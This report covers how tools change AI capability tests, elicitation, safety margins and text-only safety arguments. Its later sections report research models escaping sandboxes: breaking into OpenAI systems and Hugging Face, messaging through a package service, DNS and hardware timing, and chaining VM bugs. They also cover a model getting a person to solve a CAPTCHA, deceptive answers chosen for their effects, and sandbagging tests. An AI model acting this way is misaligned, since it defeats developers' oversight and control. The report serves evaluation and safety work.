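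Random variation between runs makes selective publication easier. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. A developer who ran a test several times and reported the best result could show a gain of that size without any real improvement. Results varied less on AutoformBench, where two models attempted 72 tasks three times each, and each model got the same result in all three runs on 69 of them.

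### A cleaner comparison

A good experiment would test one model with and without tools, preferably one trained to work both ways, like gpt-oss. Both conditions would have the same token or dollar budget. Without tools, the model could use its budget to draft several solutions, criticize them and choose one. The tasks would be unpublished and chosen so that neither condition scored near 0% or 100%.

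The grader should check the finished work in a fresh environment. AutoformBench, for example, copies only the agent's proof files into a clean version of the task and confirms that the theorem has not changed. People should also review the records of successful runs, and count refusals, crashes and time-outs separately from wrong answers. Before they see the results, the researchers should commit to publishing every comparison.

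Each condition needs several runs, and the statistics should compare the two conditions task by task. For each task, d is the share of runs that succeed with tools minus the share that succeed without them. The tool gain is the average of d over all n tasks, and its standard error is

s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of d. About twice the standard error on either side gives the usual 95% margin. This method is more precise than treating the two scores as unrelated, because some tasks are hard for a model in both conditions and others are easy in both.

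Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 tasks, running each task three times per condition and counting it as solved if at least two runs succeed. The text-only model can write up to 10,000 tokens per task and solves 80 tasks. With code execution and web search, the model can use up to 100,000 tokens per task and solves 120, a headline gain of 20 percentage points.

An outside group gives the text-only model 100,000 tokens as well, and it solves 94 tasks. The group then reads the records of the tool runs and finds that the model with tools had come across a published answer on 10 of the 120 tasks it solved. When the group blocks those pages and repeats the 10 tasks, the model solves 4 of them without a published answer.

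| Comparison | Without tools | With tools | Tool gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer published it | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Equal token budgets | 47% | 60% | 13 |
| Equal budgets, leaked answers blocked | 47% | 57% | 10 |

Correcting for the leaked tasks removes half of the headline gain. Marking all 10 as failures would have cut the gain to 8 points, which would understate it because the model could solve 4 of them without the leak.

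Suppose the model solves 32 tasks only with tools and 12 only without them. Then d is 1 for 32 tasks, −1 for 12 and 0 for the other 156, and the standard error is about 3.2 points. This gives a range of about 4 to 16 points for the 10-point gain. Treating the two scores as unrelated would have widened the range to between 0 and 20, leaving it doubtful whether the tools had helped.

The remaining 10 points still combine the effects of code execution and search, so the group adds a third condition with code but no web access. If the model then solves 53% of the tasks, code alone added 6 points and search added 4 more. The split might differ if the group added search first, because the model can use either tool for some of the same work.

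## Can a test without tools show what a model could do with them?

People who test models for safety need to know what a model could do for someone who gives it tools later. This is harder to determine than what certain tools added in a controlled experiment, and a text-only score is a poor guide to it. In Lee and colleagues' study of Windows software, Codex and Claude Code proved no flaws until they could run their test programs. A text-only test may not even rank models correctly, as the one-shot SWE-bench scores of Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo showed.

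Evaluators try to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, which is called elicitation. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists access to a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet among the standard techniques, alongside better prompts, agent scaffolds and choosing the best of several answers.

### What counts as a real failure

METR's guidelines for evaluators (2024) give three reasons for elicitation. Someone may modify the model to make it more capable, for example after stealing it or downloading published weights. Even if the weights are secure, users of a popular model will try many prompts and tools that the testers did not. Finally, a developer could have adjusted the model to fail a particular test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to hide from a tester who is trying to raise the score.

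The guidelines set a minimum. The model should be able to reason in steps, run commands and see their output, and keep track of tasks too long for its context window. The testers then read the failed runs and sort the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Examples are a refusal, or a scaffold that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
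- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. One example is a model that does arithmetic in its head when it could write code, since a model told to use code more may then use it where it shouldn't.

Under METR's scheme, testers should correct spurious failures even in the final test, or count those runs as successes. They should try to fix real failures only on a separate set of practice tasks, and accept any that remain. METR includes poor tools among the causes of spurious failures, so by this standard a failure that an ordinary interpreter would fix is weak evidence of the model's limits. METR described the scheme as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with it.

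### Converting a gain into training compute

Evaluators would like to know in advance how much elicitation might add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for gains on different tests, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement as a technique added after training:

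compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the compute developers used to train the model, and C′ is the compute they would need to reach the improved score without the added technique. A gain of 1 means the technique did not help.

Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, shows how the conversion works. Its developers trained it to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. With these tools, it beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training took 1.5 × 10²² arithmetic operations for Toolformer and 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, about 20 times as many. The gain from tools was therefore equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute, because a model without tools would have needed even more compute than GPT-3 to match Toolformer.

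The table gives their estimates for tools and agents. They calculated these from other researchers' published results and did not run new experiments.

| Technique | What it adds | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of each answer (multiple) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Five simple tools | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; about 1 on translation | 0.1% | 1 |
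| WebGPT | A web browser | About 13 on long answers to factual questions | 0.01% | 1 |
| RETRO | Passages from a text database | 43 on one set of texts; almost none on two others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 |
| LATS | An agent that writes, tests and revises code | More than 10 on short programming problems | 0 | About 80 |

The WebGPT figure is the weakest of these as evidence about tools. It compares models trained on different numbers of examples of people using the browser, so it measures the value of more examples rather than the value of the browser.

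The survey also covered prompting and other methods. Most of its techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the same study, gives the range as 5 to 20 in one place and 5 to 30 in another. UK AISI's protocol repeats 5 to 20, which has become the usual figure for what elicitation can add, but that range describes typical results from 2023 and is not a limit. Estimates for single tests ran from no gain to more than 3,900, with the highest coming from training a model to follow instructions.

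### Why the old range is a poor guide to current models

The size of a compute-equivalent gain depends on how much extra training would have helped. If a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a technique that adds g points has a gain of

10^(g / b)

LATS added about 39 points on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. With b = 15, the gain is 10^2.6, or about 400. Davidson and colleagues estimated b from only two models and warn that the result is very uncertain. The same 39 points would give a gain of about 90 if b were 20, and almost 8,000 if b were 10.

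Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, call this a serious flaw. A huge gain may mean only that extra training does little for the task. They also note that the estimate for step-by-step reasoning was above 9 on many tests in the original study, but closer to 1.5 on several tasks in later research with better-trained models. The early comparisons probably overstated the value of some techniques, because the larger models used as the baseline had been trained inefficiently for their compute.

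The method works even less well for models that learn to use tools during training. The calculation needs a comparable model without the technique, and removing the tool may not provide one if the model has come to rely on it, as Bai and colleagues' model did. The calculation also fails when scores are near the test's maximum, because they leave little room to estimate what more training would add.

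The conversion can still work for models trained to work both with and without tools. On AIME 2025, the smaller gpt-oss model with Python beat the larger one without it at all three levels of reasoning effort. The ratio of their training compute is therefore a rough lower bound on the interpreter's gain on that test. No such ratio exists for tasks that a model can't do without tools, such as operating a desktop. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimates for many agents for this reason.

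Lifland and colleagues nevertheless tried to forecast how fast these gains would accumulate for a model whose weights stay the same. By guessing how well the techniques would combine, they estimated a tenfold compute-equivalent gain per year, though other plausible guesses gave anything from fourfold to fortyfold. They asked readers not to take the number too seriously and recommended that future work track scores directly instead.

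### What evaluators gained from their own efforts

METR (2024) measured such gains directly on 195 agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. Even the simplest scaffold gave the model a shell and Python.

| GPT-4 version and scaffold | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Base model, simple scaffold | 5% |
| June 2023 release, simple scaffold | 30% |
| June 2023 release, METR's best scaffold | 38% |

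The second row shows the same model as the first after OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions and act as an assistant. That training raised the score by about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best scaffold. METR then added browsing, image input and better file editing, and trained a second model to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. These changes together added only 8 points, which could be chance.

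A test with tools can also understate what a model could do if the model has not learned to use them, as the base model's 5% shows. But that figure is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting the base model. METR also chose tasks of a difficulty likely to reveal differences, which may have exaggerated the gains. However, METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service, and full access to the weights might have produced larger gains.

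Commercial scaffolds have improved since then, so METR's simple ones might now hold models back. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this by measuring the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It compared Claude Code with ReAct, a basic agent loop, and Codex with Triframe, which proposes several actions at each step and carries out the one it rates highest.

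METR repeatedly drew random samples from the results to check whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%, which suggests it may be worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result. Earlier checks with other Claude and OpenAI models had also found no major improvement.

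The commercial scaffolds may have done no better because their developers built them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user. The result might also have been different with GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model better suited to Codex.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found a larger advantage in software repair when it compared the best outside scaffolds on SWE-bench with a basic agent loop. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, but the institute could not tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold developers have not caught up with the newest models.

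The SWE-bench Verified results in Guo and colleagues' survey show the same narrowing. For software tasks, a simple loop with a shell now comes close to the best performance. This may not hold for unfamiliar kinds of task, since the choice of scaffold still made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's puzzle games.

### Safety margins

Even a thorough test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. Evaluators can allow for later ones with a safety margin. They choose a threshold at which precautions become necessary, measure the model, add an allowance for later gains, and treat the model as safe without those precautions only if

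measured score + allowance < threshold

METR (2024) built this reasoning into an example protocol for testing whether a model can carry out harmful tasks on its own. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, starting at one to four minutes. Each level is four times as long as the one before. Adding up the model's success rates on all the levels gives a number L, which converts to a horizon in hours:

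H = 4^L / 60

If a model has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on the first five levels and zero on the rest, the rates sum to L = 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Adding an allowance of half a level would double the horizon to 3.4 hours. As a very cautious starting point, METR suggested that a model with a measured horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if the developer then quadrupled the model's training compute.

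The margin also has to cover uncertainty in the measurement. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. If the threshold were eight hours and later techniques could double the horizon, the central estimate would rise to 5.4 hours, under the threshold, but the top of the range would rise to 11.7 hours, well over it. METR's protocol would then require either more runs or treating the model as above the threshold. Some newer models have no usable estimate. According to a reply posted under *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was already beyond what METR could measure accurately.

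### Why one allowance does not fit every model

A developer might try to save money by testing a model in text alone and adding a fixed allowance for tools to the score. Suppose the allowance is 15 points and precautions apply at a score of 60%. The table applies this rule to four real pairs of scores from earlier sections. None comes from a test of dangerous abilities, but they show how much the gains vary.

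| Model and test | Without tools (%) | With 15-point allowance (%) | Measured with tools (%) | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medical questions | 55.8 | 70.8 | 49.0 | Needless precautions |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 41.4 | 56.4 | 52.2 | Correct |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, Humanity's Last Exam | 42.7 | 57.7 | 60.0 | Missed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Lean proofs | 2.6 | 17.6 | 70.9 | Missed by a wide margin |

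In the last pair, the run with tools also had a much larger budget, but someone misusing a model could spend more too. To cover that pair, the allowance would have to be at least 57.4 points. The rule would then require precautions for any model that scored 2.6% or more in text, including all the others in the table.

Adding a separate allowance for each model to its score without tools wouldn't solve the problem, because the same model's gain can vary between versions of one task. On Koplow and colleagues' puzzle, code execution added nothing to GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the shortest version but added 97 points in a longer one. Multiplying the score instead of adding to it fails whenever the model scores zero without the tool, as Codex and Claude Code did in proving the Windows flaws.

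It is better to test the model with existing tools. The allowance then has to cover only future improvements, which are still uncertain, rather than the whole difference between answering in text and using a computer. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that they believe the margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would later check the declaration by trying to beat the score.

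### What the rules require

The EU AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models that it classifies as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, this classification depends on whether a model has high-impact capabilities, which evaluators assess with "technical tools and methodologies". Here, "tools" refers to what evaluators use to assess the model rather than tools given to the model.

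The European Commission considers a model's own tools when deciding whether to designate it. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the start of the list of criteria, which includes the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output. The Commission's *Recital 111* page adds the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". The Commission's guidance on AI agents says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation, citing point (e) of the annex. A model that only outputs text could therefore fall into a different legal category once it has tools. The criteria determine which models have the extra duties, but they don't specify which tools a tester must provide.

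Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. External validity means that the results hold under real-world conditions. A developer would struggle to show this with a text-only test of a model it sells with shell access.

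AI companies also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, which tie precautions to a model's measured abilities. Epoch AI's summary of the 2023 study recommended that these frameworks include a safety buffer, so that precautions begin before a model reaches the dangerous level. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* is an outside proposal for a checklist for developers' tests, and it does not bind any company. It calls for a browser and a code interpreter in many tests, and for several attempts where an attacker could make them.

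### Does heavy elicitation exaggerate the risk?

A team of specialists that spends weeks tuning a scaffold may get results that few criminals could match. Some of those results may not carry over to new tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testers can overfit during elicitation by adapting their prompts and settings to the quirks of particular questions. It recommends tuning on roughly 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping the rest unseen for the final score. It also notes that elicitation doesn't always have to aim for the highest possible score. A test of how reliably a product works for ordinary customers should resemble ordinary use.

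For dangerous abilities, UK AISI's approach is to match the elicitation to the attacker. An amateur with a laptop, a skilled criminal group and a state differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. A result that required a specially built team of agents is little evidence of what the amateur could do, but it may be realistic for the state.

This is a good reason to report results at several levels of effort, but not to leave out ordinary tools. An amateur can run a free scaffold with a shell, and METR's comparison suggests that a basic loop gets about as much from a model as the commercial scaffolds do. There is also more reason for heavier elicitation when a model's weights are published or stolen, because attackers can keep improving their methods for years after the test.

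Evaluators' scores can also be too low. UK AISI's trends report acknowledges that the institute may underestimate what the models it tests can do at most, since it often can't fine-tune them, doesn't use the largest possible computing budgets and doesn't always build special scaffolds. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* warns separately that testers who stand in for human attackers estimate what people could deliberately get from a model, but something the model encounters in normal use might also unlock dangerous behavior. Limiting that risk requires elicitation with a different aim, even if the techniques are similar.

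## Is a system that only outputs text therefore safe?

A developer might hope to avoid the risks of tool use by never giving a model tools. The system would answer questions, and people would decide what to do with the answers. Several researchers have defended such systems with better arguments than the claim that text can't hurt anyone.

### The case for systems that answer

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for the safety of systems that only present information in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it.

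Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes the core of Karnofsky's argument, which distinguishes a "tool" from an "agent." Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect such a program to trick its user, because it isn't instructed to bring about a result.

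Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued for picturing advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a component, instead of as a single mind with goals. Some of these services would act on the world, so the protection comes from limiting each job, not from withholding tools. Drexler did not dismiss the danger from agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler calls the importance of such concerns "assumed, not debated".

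In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. To keep it from becoming an agent, they would train it toward a fixed objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or restrict it to questions about hypothetical situations. One use they suggest is helping researchers build smarter systems, a job they consider particularly dangerous to give to agents.

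These proposals for tool AI require more than limiting a system to text output. A model trained by reinforcement learning to complete tasks may have learned to pursue goals, and removing its shell access doesn't undo that training. The arguments for tool AI therefore don't automatically apply to a text-only version of a model that also works as an agent.

### The pull toward agents

Gwern argues that competition will push people from tools to agents, partly because waiting for a person is slow. If a person accounts for a share h of the time each decision takes, and the software becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

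1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If a human overseer causes half the delay in a trading program, making the software ten times faster makes the whole process only about 1.8 times faster, and no improvement in the software can more than double the overall speed. People can also lower the quality of the result. Gwern writes that in chess contests that paired people with programs, human players at first chose most of the moves, but by about 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

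Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside resources to consult. An agent can always limit itself to answering, so it should do at least as well as a tool. Lin and Xu's proof about models with an interpreter begins with the same kind of argument.

But as Gwern acknowledges, this holds only if the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. Many of the models in the experiments had not learned this. For example, most of the models Paturi and colleagues tested did worse on easy questions when they had an irrelevant tool.

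Another reply is that most of a model's ability comes from training on huge amounts of fixed text, and that agency is a thin layer on top. The text-only systems that reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad fit this view, but they don't refute Gwern, who counts choices about what to compute as a kind of agency, even in a system with no outside access. If the layer is thin, it is also easy to add, as the tiny mini-SWE-agent scaffold shows.

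Karnofsky also wrote that tools "ought to be our default picture" of how human-level AI would work, a prediction that *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* revisits. It has been a poor forecast of products, since developers now sell agents such as Claude Code and Codex and train models to work in them. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's post in 2012 described the same shift in ordinary automation. Once a script reliably answered a question, the administrator let it act with as little human input as possible. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool could itself recommend the change. If asked for the best plan within its owner's resources, it might propose putting the AI in charge, because the AI is one of the most effective of those resources.

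Karnofsky was right, though, that the two steps can be separated. Even when GPT-6 Astra attacks a network, it produces only text, some of which a scaffold runs as commands. "Text-only" therefore describes how someone has deployed a model, and the same weights can be text-only in one deployment and control a computer in another.

### What the size of the gains implies

If tools add a lot, a model's score without them is a poor guide to what the same model could do with them. Codex proved none of the Windows flaws until it could run its test programs. Anyone who had judged it harmless from that initial score of zero would have been wrong once a user gave it a way to run code.

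If tools add little to a model's performance, its text-only score is a better guide to what it can do, but removing the tools also removes little of its ability. For example, GPT-5.5 did almost as well on Ran and colleagues' environmental problems when it answered in prose as when it used code. If a developer took away its code interpreter, anyone who could read its answers would still have access to nearly all of its skill at such problems.

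A low score is reassuring only if the model gets it both with and without tools, after testers have seriously tried to raise it. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the tasks tested and the techniques tried.

Access still matters, because a text-only model can't itself transfer money, delete a file or log in to a server, however well it can plan to. How much protection this provides depends on which people or programs could carry out the action instead.

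### When the developer withholds access

Limiting a model to text output gives the most protection when the developer keeps the weights secure, connects nothing to the model and can stop anyone else from connecting anything to it. The model then can't take any action that needs a connection unless a person or overlooked software carries it out.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes two incidents at OpenAI that show how hard it is to withhold only some kinds of access. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, a research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face. In the other incident, agents that should have been isolated from one another used an internal service for software packages to leave messages and to reach the internet.

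On September 20, an agent working on a search exercise used a misconfigured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

The models in these incidents had tools. A model without tools can't write files to a package service or send a DNS request, so the incidents are weak evidence that a text-only system would escape. They are much better evidence that a capable model with code execution may find its own way to the internet. Giving a model an interpreter permits more than it appears to, because the model can look for a way out using the same skill at finding flaws that makes it useful to a security team.

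A developer must also check that no software acts on the text. Some chat programs automatically load an image from any web address in the model's answer. The address can contain private details from the conversation, which the request sends to whoever runs the site. A system that its developer considers text-only can therefore cause a network request that no person approved.

### When a user can add the tools

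Most commercial models are available through a programming interface that takes text and returns text. Even if the developer supplies no tools, a customer can write a scaffold that runs the model's commands and sends back the results. The developer can still watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. These measures provide real protection, but limiting the interface to text adds very little.

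The developer loses even that control once the weights are published. Anyone with suitable hardware can connect the model to a shell, train it further and keep improving the scaffold, and the developer can't withdraw the copy. Whether people use a model through an interface or download its weights, the relevant evidence is a test with good tools and a margin for later improvements. A score without tools is not a substitute, because nothing stops users from adding them.

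### When a person carries out the instructions

A person with a laptop can do much of what a scaffold does by running the programs a model writes and pasting the output into the conversation. In Koplow and colleagues' puzzle, one short program would have replaced thousands of exact steps, so a user who ran it once would have recovered much of the gain from code execution. A person can also relay feedback, though more slowly. In one scaffold, Kimi-K2.6 typically consulted SWE-Test's checker only a few times per target, which anyone could do by hand. Relying on a person is a much greater limitation for work that requires thousands of attempts or quick reactions to a changing network.

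Some of the first research on language models in hacking used models that could only output text. In 2023 Deng, Liu and colleagues tested models on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. They used 13 practice machines and divided the work into 182 steps. The models had no connection to the machines, so a person typed in the commands that a model suggested and reported the results back.

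The researchers also built PentestGPT, which used several model sessions to keep track of the attack and plan the next step. With GPT-4, it completed 58.6% more steps than GPT-4 did when testers used it directly. In a hacking contest, it finished 24th out of 248 teams. A person executed the commands in both conditions, so the 58.6% gain measures the value of better-organized text. Because the study had no group working without a model, it doesn't show how much the models added to what the testers could have done alone.

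In biology, someone has to do laboratory work as well as run the program. Early experiments measured only written answers. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial in which 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI randomly assigned some participants to use only the internet and the others to use GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

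Later models helped novices far more on work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The group with models was 4.16 times as accurate (95% CI 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did even better alone, so the novices were not getting everything out of them. A trial with novices can understate what a more skilled user would get from the same text.

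*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best evidence about physical work. It reports a randomized trial of 153 novices that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. For safety, the novices practiced laboratory tasks that only resembled parts of a dangerous procedure. One group had language models and the internet, and the other had only the internet.

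| Outcome | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the whole set of core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row corresponds to about four people versus five, so the models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

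This is moderately good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent laboratory workers, but weaker evidence that they were no help. By a rough calculation, the result for the whole set of tasks is compatible with a change in the success rate anywhere from a drop of 9 percentage points to a rise of 6, and a rise of 6 points would have nearly doubled it. Much stronger models have also come out since.

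The contrast with the computer tasks suggests that a lack of practical skill limited these novices more than a lack of information did. If so, text is less dangerous when the reader has never worked in a laboratory than when the reader has. A model's answer is also much closer to a completed act in hacking, where the act consists of running commands.

All these people knew what they were trying to do. A person may also carry out a harmful plan without realizing that it is harmful, which was one of Eliezer Yudkowsky's objections to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Suppose a system recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. Its users may be unable to check the prediction without testing the protein in a laboratory, and by then they are already acting on the answer.

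Requiring the system to explain its plans doesn't fully solve this. Yudkowsky points out that a system that chooses answers for their results may give a false prediction because believing it will lead the user to the "right" result. Telling the system to "just make suggestions" doesn't specify how it should choose among them. This objection applies most to a system that predicts its users well and selects its answers by their effects. It applies less to Google Maps, or to a Scientist AI if its developers succeed in keeping its training independent of such effects.

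A model that lacks a tool can also get a person to do the task. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, mentions an OpenAI model that thought of a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. Such a plan requires a way to reach a person, which a chatbot already has through its conversations with users.

### Training without live internet access

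OpenAI has responded to its incidents by treating access to tools as a risk in itself. After the July incident, the company suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It soon restored a more restricted form of code execution, then reviewed the other work case by case.

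After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. In October, it announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it had moved this work offline, and in November it made this restriction part of a broader policy, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The models now practice on a stored copy of the web, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports OpenAI's reasoning that live access is useful for teaching a model to browse but also gives a misaligned agent, one whose aims differ from its developers', a chance to affect systems outside the developers' control. The restriction will stay until OpenAI judges its safeguards good enough to relax it.

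OpenAI told its strongest models to break through the new barriers, in tests that used hundreds of billions of tokens. According to Kitson, some escaped from their virtual machines by combining several software bugs, and others passed messages between isolated machines by manipulating hardware timing. OpenAI fixed the flaws but concluded that complete isolation isn't feasible yet, because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections. It therefore also monitors the models, and a central control can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order.

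The restriction ends when OpenAI's employees start using a model in their work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI regards this step as a large change in risk and requires tests of the model's behavior beforehand. The weights may be the same before and after the step, so OpenAI is judging the combination of a model and its access. It relies most on restricting access during training, when it has the least evidence about how the model behaves.

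These models still run code, so they are not text-only. OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of how much the offline rule lowers the risk. But the company accepted delays and extra costs to remove one kind of access, which would make little sense if it thought good behavior in training was enough protection.

### What a text-only safety argument would need

OpenAI now wants developers to write structured safety documents before they continue training frontier models. Ideally these would be safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines as comprehensive arguments about risk based on evidence. An argument of this kind for a text-only system would have to establish several things:

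- No software executes the output, forwards it or loads anything from it without a person's decision. Someone has tried to defeat this arrangement, and the check covers the whole product, including any plug-ins and the programs that display the answers.
- Users can't add tools. If the weights are public or the interface allows automated requests, the developer can't show this, and the argument has to rest on the model's behavior and abilities with tools.
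- The developer knows what the model can do with tools anyway, from tests with a realistic budget. This shows how much depends on the barrier, and what thieves would gain by stealing the weights.
- The text doesn't give people too much help in causing harm. Trials should include users with relevant skills as well as novices, use the current model, and have enough participants to detect an increase that would matter.
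- People who act on the answers can recognize harmful ones. A rule that a person must approve every action isn't evidence of this, because the person may approve whatever appears on the screen.
- The developer will repeat the analysis when the model, its users or its connections change. Adding web search to a chatbot may take one line in a settings file, and it can invalidate most of the argument.

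Developers can test human review by planting harmful suggestions among ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers catch all of 100 planted suggestions, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a system that produced 10,000 harmful suggestions a year would get about 300 past them. The real number could be higher if the planted suggestions were easier to recognize than the model's own.
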